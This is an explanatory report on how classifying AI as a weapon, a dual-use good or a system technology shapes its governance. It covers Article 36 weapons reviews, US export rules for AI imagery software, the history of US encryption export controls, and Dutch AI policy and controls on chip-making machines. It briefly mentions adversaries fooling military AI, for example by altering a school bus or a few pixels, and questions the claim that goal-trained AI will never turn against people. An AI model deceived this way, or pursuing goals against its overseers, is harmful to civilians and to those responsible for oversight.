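# How classifying AI as a weapon, a dual-use good or a system technology shapes its governance

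## The three categories and the law attached to each

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, usually trained on large amounts of data, that recognises images, writes text or code, or makes plans. Governments place it in three main categories. In law, a weapon is an item or system designed or used to injure or destroy, and the laws of war, arms treaties and munitions lists govern it. A dual-use good is an item, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, and its export may need a licence. "System technology" is a term from the WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government, for a technology that spreads everywhere and changes society unpredictably, as electricity did. The category affects which authority takes charge, what a developer or an army must do, and what no one is required to do.

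Much depends on whether the law regulates the chips AI runs on, the trained model, the finished system around the model, or a particular use. A model consists of numbers, called *model weights*, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Weights are easy to copy and send abroad, which makes them a poor fit for laws designed for physical goods crossing borders. Lawmakers also need something to measure, and for large models they often choose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

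A fairly simple model that finds vehicles in satellite photographs could help a city count parked cars or an air force look for tanks. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, the philosopher Martin Hähnel (2024) gives a starker example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out military targets or, after some adaptation, cancer cells.

### Labels, classifications and exclusions

A *label* is a document's description of AI, while a *classification* is a legal category with duties attached. *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, an encyclopedia-style article from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes AI as a dual-use, general-purpose or enabling technology. These terms are labels because nobody needs a licence as a result of the article's description.

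"Dual use" has both informal and legal meanings, and Hähnel counts four definitions. One, used in newspapers, is roughly research that could lead to disaster in the wrong hands. Another is the legal definition in the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which covers items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". That definition alone would cover most software, but Annex I of the regulation narrows the scope by listing items that exporters need a licence for. Hähnel objects that the legal approach shows which materials count as dual-use but not what they have in common. This is a fair philosophical objection, but it may matter less to exporters, who can check whether an item is on the list.

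A *scope exclusion* is a clause that places certain uses or users outside a law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems for purely military use. This exclusion creates no duties and does not make those systems weapons in law. They are regulated only if another law covers them, and sometimes no other law does.

Where duties exist, they need not concern how the AI behaves. An *oversight duty* is a legal duty to report, test, license, review or keep a human in charge, such as an exporter's duty to obtain a licence. An *alignment requirement* is a rule that a model or system must behave as intended and stay within set limits, or that someone must test whether it does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026) describes something similar in weapons law. Technical experts have to satisfy a reviewer that an AI system is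 predictable and secure, and if they cannot, the reviewer may restrict its use or rule it out. A compulsory test of behaviour is both an oversight duty and an alignment requirement. But a government can supervise an AI product for years without checking whether it works as intended, and export control comes close to doing that.

### Weapons

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern how armies fight. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect. These rules apply whatever technology an attack uses, including AI, so nobody has to classify the software first.

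Classification matters before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It must keep a weapon out of service if its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and put conditions on its use if it would be prohibited only in some. Some states outside the treaty have adopted similar procedures, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

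Each state reviews its own weapons. It can set up a standing committee, appoint a defence ministry official or, in Buchan's reading, even leave the review to a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Buchan reasonably doubts that a commander in the field could get the technical knowledge needed to review an AI system.

Whether the vehicle-finding model needs a review depends on where the air force puts it. If it steers a missile to a target, it is part of a weapon system and the review covers it. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, this way because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to engaging it. The case is harder when the model only suggests targets on an analyst's screen, as a *decision-support system*, software that analyses data or proposes targets while a person formally decides. Buchan argues that such software is still a "means" of warfare,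 which includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this view, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which sift data to suggest people and buildings for attack, count as means of warfare even though officers make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not count.

The argument is persuasive, but the United States is not a party to the protocol. It conducts reviews as a matter of policy, and only of weapons and weapon systems. An American targeting aid that is not an integral part of a weapon could therefore go into service without a review.

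AI systems are also hard to review. A model may distinguish soldiers from civilians accurately in every test while its developers cannot explain why, and Buchan remarks that its compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". The training data may not resemble the place where the army uses the system. A system that keeps learning after deployment may develop behaviour that nobody tested. An enemy can also change how objects look, for example by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. A reviewer with such doubts can limit the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or insist on direct human control throughout.

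States disagree about when a weapon needs another legal review. Australia's guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan thinks this goes too far and that an existing weapon becomes "new" only after a material change. Under that test, cyber-defence software that starts attacking enemy networks would need a fresh review, but a drone that has become lighter would not. The test will be difficult to apply to software that learns in service, because its owners may not notice a material change.

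Compliance is a bigger problem than any of this. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries had known reviews. States also tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given AI weapon passed a strict review, a lax one or none.

Some arms treaties ban or restrict particular weapons, and others regulate the trade in them. The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for authorising exports of conventional weapons and is meant to keep them from reaching unauthorised users. It had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026), but key suppliers and buyers remain outside it, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The ICRC (2026) wants new binding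 rules for *autonomous weapon systems*, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The UN convention on conventional weapons works by consensus, and in November 2026 Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the convention's conference report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

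Governments also keep munitions lists, which specify the military items whose export needs a licence. These lists cover more than hardware; the British list published in December 2025 includes military "goods, software and technology" (UK government, 2025). A common test is whether an item was designed for military use. The Canadian list, for example, includes aircraft and drones "specially designed or modified for military use" (Global Affairs Canada). Under such a test, a vehicle-detection model for commercial mapping would probably stay off the list, while a version that a defence firm had retrained for a missile would probably be on it, even though the two models' weights might differ very little.

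### Dual-use goods: how an export decision works

An exporter whose product is not on a munitions list next checks the dual-use list. A US rule from January 2020, which concerns software similar to the vehicle-finding model, shows how this decision is made.

An exporter first checks the control list, which in the United States is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a rule from the Department of Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, created ECCN 0D521 for software that trains a neural network to analyse satellite and similar imagery. The Departments of Defense and State agreed to the entry. The law allows such entries when an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage,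 or when foreign policy justifies control.

Next come the technical parameters. The 2020 entry applied only to software with all of these features:

1. It offers a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, as samples.
2. It evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the samples.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to detect the object.
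4. It finds the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini advised that software lacking even one of these features was probably outside the entry, but that separate programs that together had all four were probably inside it. A bare file of weights has no graphical interface and trains nothing, so the company that built the vehicle-finding model might have needed a licence to export its training software, but none under this entry to export the finished model.

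The exporter then checks the destination. This was quick for 0D521 because exports to every country except Canada required a licence. Under many other entries, the licence requirement varies by country.

The end user matters separately from the country, so a product that is easy to sell to one customer can be nearly impossible to sell to another. The 2020 rule made one exception, for certain shipments by or to US government agencies. Governments also name recipients who face tighter limits. On 25 November 2026 the Council of the EU announced that it had added 15 entities with links to Russia's defence sector to such a list, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026).

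If an export needs a licence, the exporter applies with the item's ECCN, a detailed description and technical specifications. Officials decided applications under 0D521 case by case.

An item that appears on no list may still need a licence under a "catch-all control". Kenya's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (Mzalendo, 2026) defines this as a power to control any unlisted item, software or technology because of concerns about weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery or certain military end uses. Such a clause could cover the bare weights if the buyer were, for example, a foreign missile programme. An export does not have to involve a physical shipment. The recitals of the EU regulation (EUR-Lex) also deal with software sent abroad by electronic media, fax or telephone.

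All of these are oversight duties. The 2020 rule never requires officials to find out whether the model is accurate or whether it does what its maker intended. Its parameters describe the software's functions, and the rest of the process concerns who will get the software and where.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 0D521 entry was temporary, as such listings last one year. The Bureau can extend a listing for two more years if the United States has proposed the same control to an international export control regime. Any extension beyond three years requires a special finding by a senior official. Otherwise the item moves to EAR99, the class for items that are subject to US export rules but not listed individually.

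The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control until January 2023, the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still lists 6 January 2023 as the end date and shows no later amendment. So this early US control on a specific kind of AI software appears to have lapsed after three years, unless the Bureau moved the software to another export control classification number.

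Wassenaar is the successor to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members and their partners agreed on the new body in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and almost all EU states. China and Israel are not members. Each member controls its own licensing, and no member can veto another's export or review it in advance, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Changes to the lists require consensus, so a single member can keep a new item off them.

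Russia has used that power to block updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The trade journal WorldECR (2024) reported that by late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia. The members still agreed on some updates in December 2025, when they revised entries on lasers and on imaging sensors and cameras, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They scheduled their next plenary for December 2026. SIPRI likewise found that in 2025 the existing regimes were under real strain and made small updates, but that there was no significant effort to dismantle them.

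Meanwhile, governments have begun to write control lists without waiting for consensus. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries with national controls on emerging technologies, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Under EU law, once the Commission has published a national list, other member states can require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The 2025 version of the EU's common list also added items that EU states supported but the regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

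The newest version took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB, lists among the additions more integrated circuits and equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest chips. It lists no trained AI models, probably because engineers can measure a chip against a parameter, whereas it is much harder to specify what makes a model's weights dangerous. The same difference partly explains US controls on AI chips.

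### System technologies

Calling AI a system technology attaches no treaty, control list or licence to it, because the term is a label and not a legal classification. A weapons review requires a weapon to examine, and an export control entry requires an item with parameters. Electricity, another system technology, is neither, although it powers both radar stations and household appliances.

The bidt article compares AI with electricity and concludes that arms control through bans on types of weapon and limits on their number often suits such technologies badly, because banning or restricting the technology itself is generally neither possible nor desirable. The remaining option is to define the limits of legitimate use, and many parties have an interest in where those limits fall, including large technology groups, start-ups and national interest groups.

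Countries govern electricity through wiring codes, appliance safety standards, grid regulators and courts that decide who pays when a house burns down, rather than through a single law. Governments that see AI as a similar system technology use similar tools. They write general rules for risky uses and let technical standards define terms such as "accurate" for a given product. They also fund institutions with staff who can check compliance. The main advantage of this approach is its reach, since most uses of AI involve neither an attack nor an export. The drawback is that classifying AI as a system technology creates no legal duties by itself, so developers have none where no specific law imposes them.

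The vehicle-finding model therefore has no fixed status here. In many countries, a firm that adapted it to find cancer cells would have to show a medical regulator that it works, which is an alignment requirement. A farmer who used it to count tractors would probably face no special rules.

Suppose the model regularly mistakes school buses for army trucks. An Article 36 review could keep it off the battlefield for that reason, or confine it to places without civilians. Under an export rule like 0D521, the mistake would not affect whether the exporter needed a licence. In a city's traffic count, it would make some statistics wrong. If a European army adopted the model for purely military use, the AI Act's requirements would not apply, because the Act excludes such use, even though the mistake could kill children there. The laws of war would still bind the people who ordered an attack, but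 any check on the software beforehand would depend largely on the Article 36 review, if the state carried one out.

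## Encryption software: from munition to ordinary export, 1992–2000

Writers on AI policy often cite the United States' decision to move encryption software from its munitions list to its dual-use list. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history, its main users were governments and armies, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and ordinary computer users needed it too. American officials feared that strong encryption sold abroad would stop them from reading the messages of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers.

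The rules of the time relied on key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

### On the munitions list

In the early 1990s the State Department licensed nearly all encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, exporters had to register with the government and apply for a licence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications. Courts could not review decisions to put an item on the munitions list, and officials did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold the same thing.

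In practice this came close to a ban, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration agreed to loosen the controls in a deal with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group that thought annual sales of encryption software could pass $5 billion within five years. According to Bruce Schneier's handbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the deal made licensing easier for two algorithms, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. The State Department also allowed exports of some products using the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard for unclassified data, to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Software companies wanted more, and in 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls. The House Intelligence Committee struck it out after heavy lobbying by the NSA.

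Publishing was risky too, because showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export, even at a conference inside the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. According to the appeal ruling in his later lawsuit, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition. He would need a licence for the source code, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper, although the department dropped its claim to the paper after he sued. Snuffle was partly a political point about the regulations, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common mathematical tool. Bernstein had shown how to build encryption from these functions. Another programmer, Philip Zimmermann, faced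 a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet.

### The move to the dual-use list

Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the terms on 15 November for moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. On 30 December, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptographic items from the Munitions List except those made or adapted for military use.

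The Commerce Department now issued the licences, but Clinton placed encryption under unusually strict rules for a dual-use good. The law provided for officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton suspended those provisions for encryption on the ground that the relevant facts were classified. The Justice Department gained a vote on the committees that reviewed exports, which gave law enforcement a formal say over encryption even as a civilian good. Clinton also declared that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information in it. This wording was probably meant to address Judge Marilyn Patel's ruling in Bernstein's case, seven months earlier, that source code was speech.

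The detailed rules came from the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of today's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) gave exporters four main routes:

- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys needed a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days.
- Products with 56-bit keys needed a review and a business plan for developing or selling "key recovery" products. The exporter had to renew this permission every six months, and the scheme would end after 1998.
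- Key-recovery products could have keys of any length, after a review and usually once the Bureau had accepted an agent to hold the spare keys.
- Everything else generally needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided case by case.

Key recovery let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. This was the closest the encryption rules came to an alignment requirement, since it specified something the product had to do, but its purpose was to give the government access. The rules did not require the encryption to be secure, and weak products were approved for export more easily than strong ones.

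A book of encryption source code could be exported without a licence, but the same code on a floppy disk needed one. Posting the code on a website counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. Unlike most other software, encryption software remained controlled even after it was made public.

The Bureau said the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls", which was largely accurate. Although encryption had changed category, an exporter with a strong product and no interest in key recovery still had to ask permission and wait for a decision.

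### Bernstein's free-speech case

Bernstein had sued in February 1995. Patel ruled for him twice, against the State Department's regulations in December 1996 and against the Commerce Department's in August 1997. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one.

The central question was whether the licensing rules imposed a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which the First Amendment almost never allows. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to establish that source code is expression. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which another program translates into *object code* for the computer to run. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method exactly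 and lets colleagues test it. Under the licensing system, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard she called "little better than no constraint at all". They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

The government replied that it was regulating what the code did to a computer and had no interest in the ideas. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has a little functionality. Otherwise, the government could license talking once computers obeyed spoken commands, which Fletcher expected soon. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that exporting source code is more like conduct than speech because few people can read it and most who obtain it simply want to keep their messages secret.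 Nelson was surely right about most users, but his description fits Snuffle badly because Bernstein had left out the hash function, and the code could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

Fletcher and colleagues kept the ruling narrow, giving no opinion on object code and accepting that much software is not expressive. Lawyers writing in FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) thought the ruling would force the government to rethink its whole encryption policy if it survived, which they called a huge "if". The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules before that hearing, and the court returned the case to the lower court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer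 had standing to sue.

A judge in Washington rejected a similar claim by Philip Karn, who had permission to export a book of source code but not a disk with the same code. In Ohio, the law professor Peter Junger lost in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected speech.

### The rules of 2000

The government had been relaxing its export controls for some time. In 1997 it allowed keys of any length in products designed for financial transactions. In 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world after a single review, without requiring any promise about key recovery. It also gave insurers, health companies and, with some limits, online merchants the same treatment as banks. On 16 September 1999 it announced that it would drop the limit on key length for most customers.

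The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any key length to any private customer abroad, and could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. It could start shipping to private customers 30 days after filing a complete review request unless the Bureau objected. Other sales to governments still needed a licence, as did exports of military encryption, which stayed on the Munitions List. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained prohibited.

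Anyone publishing free source code now only had to email the Bureau the web address or a copy by the time of posting, and nobody reviewed it. The Bureau also said that posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as knowingly exporting to a forbidden destination. In February 2000 it reportedly told Bernstein that he could put his code online.

In October 2000, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) removed the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of governments for the EU and eight other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) then widened the treatment of mass-market products. Strong encryption stayed on the dual-use list throughout. Exceptions to the licence requirement freed exporters, and the 1996 reclassification mattered mainly because it put encryption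 under a department that could write such exceptions.

### Why the controls loosened

Commercial pressure explains more of the loosening of export controls than any other factor. It produced the 1992 deal, and the later exceptions covered one group of paying customers after another. By 1999 it had also reached Congress, where the SAFE Act, a bill to free most encryption exports, had 258 co-sponsors among the 435 members of the House. Two House committees rewrote the bill to allow strict controls, and it never passed, but that much support gave the administration good reason to loosen the rules before Congress did.

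The companies' best argument was foreign availability. They told Congress that customers would buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers and that it was impractical to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners. Since 1996, officials had refused to treat that argument as binding. By January 2000 they were promising that American exporters would not lose out if the EU freed its own encryption trade, and the October rule soon followed.

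The courts probably had a narrower effect. The government announced its new policy four months after Fletcher's ruling and two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew it, so the legal threat still existed at the time. The ruling fits well with the policy's special treatment of public source code. But it did not settle whether object code is speech, so it cannot easily explain why the government freed finished commercial products. The relaxations of 1997 and 1998 also came before the ruling.

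The controls were hard to enforce throughout. The government could not sensibly stop someone abroad from typing in a program out of a legally exported book, and Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that the controls "failed" because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software. That is a fair judgment of the final outcome but somewhat too strong for the decade as a whole. For years the rules limited many American products sold abroad to 40-bit keys, and even in 2000 the government retained its technical reviews and its control over many sales to foreign states.

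### Are model weights like encryption?

Brundage, Avin and colleagues had already compared encryption with AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in an appendix of questions for further research. They saw four similarities: both technologies run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. They warned that governments might therefore turn to the same export controls for AI, and suggested that this could be a mistake and would at least require great care.

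The comparison between AI and encryption no longer holds for hardware. An encryption program ran on any home computer, and a competent programmer could rebuild it from a published description. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, from a paper alone, because training one takes a large cluster of AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the normal scale for such work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run these models. A government that wants to slow a rival's training can therefore try to restrict its access to hardware, an option the NSA never had with encryption.

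The comparison with encryption becomes much stronger once training ends. The weights are a single computer file, as *Certified Safe* (2024) points out, and anyone who obtains it has the same model as the company that trained it, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. When developers publish the weights, as Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba do, export licensing cannot call them back, just as it could not call back Zimmermann's program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues on these grounds that open weights resemble encryption more than they resemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that governance should shift towards hardware. Governing hardware is sensible for training, but it does less about models already in circulation, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

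Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so a government can cut off foreign users long after release. It could not do that with an encryption program already on someone's disk. The lesson of the 1990s therefore applies most directly to published weights, and less to the closed-model weights that the United States briefly put on its control list in 2025.

Key length also has no good equivalent in AI. It measured fairly directly how hard a message would be to break, which was what worried the NSA, while training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

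Bernstein's argument would also be harder to make for weights. The court protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Weights are files of billions of numbers, which are closer to object code, and a court asked to protect their publication would have to address the question Fletcher left open.

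## The Netherlands and other national strategies: AI as a system technology

In June 2018 the Dutch government asked the WRR, its advisory council, how AI would affect the values of Dutch society. The council finished its report in 2021. The minister left the reply to the next cabinet, partly because of the report's length and number of recommendations, according to the Dutch government's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021). That cabinet accepted the council's term "system technology" in October 2022. Less than a year later, it began requiring export licences for advanced chip-making machines as dual-use goods.

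### From general-purpose technology to system technology

*Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), the report's English summary, builds on the concept of a *general-purpose technology*. Economists coined the term in the 1990s for an invention that spreads to many sectors and products, keeps improving, and raises productivity when firms combine it with other technologies and new ways of working. The council found all three features in AI, although the evidence on productivity was still limited because most applications were new.

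The concept of a general-purpose technology mostly helps governments decide where to spend money. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised the work around cables and motors, which took a long time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A government that expects AI to follow the same path will pay for training, data and networks. The concept is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe.

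The council chose a new term to draw attention to how technology and society change each other, often unpredictably. It noted that economists disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been, so it picked four for comparison: the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. It set no threshold or measurement to separate a system technology from an ordinary one.

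### The five tasks

From the history of these technologies the council derived five tasks for a society that is taking up a new one.

*Demystification* means replacing myths with realistic expectations. People once hoped that railways would bring world peace, and Thomas Edison tried to discredit a rival's form of electricity by linking it with executions. Prins and colleagues list eight myths about AI, including that it is neutral and that it will soon match human intelligence. To counter the second, they cite a poll in which leading scientists estimated that this was about eighty years away, which now looks far too long. They also dismiss the fear that AI will turn against people, arguing that a will to power comes from human biology, not intelligence. They point out that aeroplanes fly like birds but never feel an urge to build nests. But developers train AI systems to pursue goals, which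 nobody does with aeroplanes.

*Contextualisation* means creating the conditions in which the technology works. Cars needed paved roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and AI needs chips, data and people who can tell when it has gone wrong. As part of this, the council suggested requiring a licence only for people whose use of AI affects citizens' lives, just as electricians need a licence but other users of electricity do not.

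*Engagement* involves people whom companies and governments tend to overlook. In late nineteenth-century New York, a scandal over electrocuted workers led to a movement for safer electricity. Prins and colleagues complain that too little attention goes to whether AI systems "actually do what they are supposed to do". The report's closest recommendation to an alignment requirement is that governments should require feedback from users and affected citizens wherever public bodies use AI for serious matters such as housing, subsidies or fraud detection.

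*Regulation* faces the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to write good rules, and by the time they do, the technology has become very hard to change. Even so, governments took on a larger role with each of the earlier technologies. They introduced safety standards and driving licences for cars, and the United States brought electricity to the countryside with the Rural Electrification Act of 1936. The council wanted a long-term legislative agenda for the digital world, similar to the plans countries make for housing, roads and forests.

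The last task, *positioning*, concerns competition and security. Railways were central to the Franco-Prussian War, and the combustion engine to both world wars. Countries often tried to keep such technologies to themselves, but according to the council, none managed to keep the lead within its own borders.

### Security and defence

Prins and colleagues give three reasons why a ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult. First, autonomy is hard to define. A weapon that keeps firing at a target selected by a person until the target is destroyed may or may not count as autonomous, and even a landmine detonates without further human action. Second, the technology is dual-use, since software that follows a wedding car to film it could also follow a vehicle to destroy it. Third, most supporters of a ban, such as Ecuador, Ghana and the Vatican, have little military capability in this area, while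 the United States, China, Israel and Russia are far more reluctant.

The council also recognised that AI would speed up military decisions and that enemies would try to fool AI systems. Changing a few pixels had already led one neural network to mistake a car for an elephant. But the council's security recommendation covers neither issue. In it, the council asks the government to strengthen its defences against "information warfare", such as deepfakes and targeted propaganda, and against the export of "digital authoritarianism", meaning surveillance and censorship tools. European firms sell such tools too, and the council wanted governments to prohibit those exports, which requires export control.

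### What the cabinet adopted

The Dutch government's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), dated 7 October, endorsed the council's conclusion that AI is a system technology and not an "ordinary" one. Six ministers and state secretaries signed the letter, but the defence minister did not. Its annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, answers the council's recommendations one by one.

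| WRR recommendation | Cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government | Agreed, citing training and small pilot projects |
| 2. Improve public understanding, starting with registers of government algorithms | Agreed, and promised to make a register compulsory for government bodies |
| 3. Choose an "AI identity" by picking priority fields | Declined to pick sectors |
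| 4. Train and certify people who work with AI | Supported training, but left standards of competence to the coming EU AI Act |
| 5. Strengthen civil society groups | Agreed, mainly through existing programmes |
| 6. Ensure feedback between developers, users and affected people | Agreed, relying on the draft AI Act and a guideline for public bodies |
| 7. Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Saw no use in broad advance choices about how to regulate |
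| 8. Legislate on surveillance and concentrated power | Agreed, mostly through EU law |
| 9. Pursue "AI diplomacy" | Agreed |
| 10. Defend against information warfare and curb exports of digital authoritarianism | Pointed to export controls and investment screening |
| 11. Set up a coordination centre under a committee of ministers | Set up a committee of senior officials |

The cabinet agreed most readily where it already had a programme or where the EU was writing the law. Its clearest new commitments, the compulsory register and money for an algorithm supervisor that would start work in 2023, both concern oversight. A register lets citizens see which algorithms a government office uses and why, but it does not ensure that those algorithms work well.

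The register also filled slowly. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5 per cent of the AI systems it counted in 70 government organisations were in the public register. The organisations themselves classed most of these systems as "minimal risk". The auditors warned that such systems can still carry risks, particularly for privacy (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

The cabinet also softened the council's final recommendation. The council had wanted ministers to take political responsibility for AI, but the officials' committee only gave them better advice. Three years later, the national digitalisation strategy from the Dutch government (2025) criticised "fragmented policies" and called for central coordination, which was roughly what the council had argued for in 2021. Officials have since started work on a government-wide centre of AI expertise and common standards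 that auditors can check, according to NL Digital Government.

On weapons, the cabinet went further than the council. It held that human judgement must remain part of the use of every weapon, but called autonomous weapon systems indispensable for defending the kingdom and allied territory. This position came from an earlier cabinet statement on autonomous weapons, not from the idea of AI as a system technology. The cabinet also announced an international conference on military AI for 2023, which took place in The Hague.

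### Chip-making machines as dual-use goods

Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade, was one of the six signatories in October 2022. On 23 June 2023 she also signed the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), which required exporters of advanced chip-making equipment to apply for a licence from 1 September. The equipment matters to AI because manufacturers use it to make the chips on which developers train and run large models. The most important exporter is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers.

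The EU's common dual-use list did not yet include this equipment, so the minister used a power in the EU regulation that lets a member state add items for reasons of public security. According to the explanatory note, advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapon systems, including weapons of mass destruction, so officials need to know the end user beforehand. The note does not mention AI. The ministry expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

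The rule identifies the machines by measurements. For those using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) or more, it first asks for the smallest feature the machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. ASML's immersion machines, which place water between the lens and the wafer, reach 1.35. With 193 nm light, that gives about 36 nm, which is under the rule's limit of 45 nm. A machine without water reaches about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so it needs no licence under this entry. The second measurement is how accurately the machine lines up a new layer of the circuit with the one below. In 2023, the rule covered machines with an error of 1.50 nm or less.

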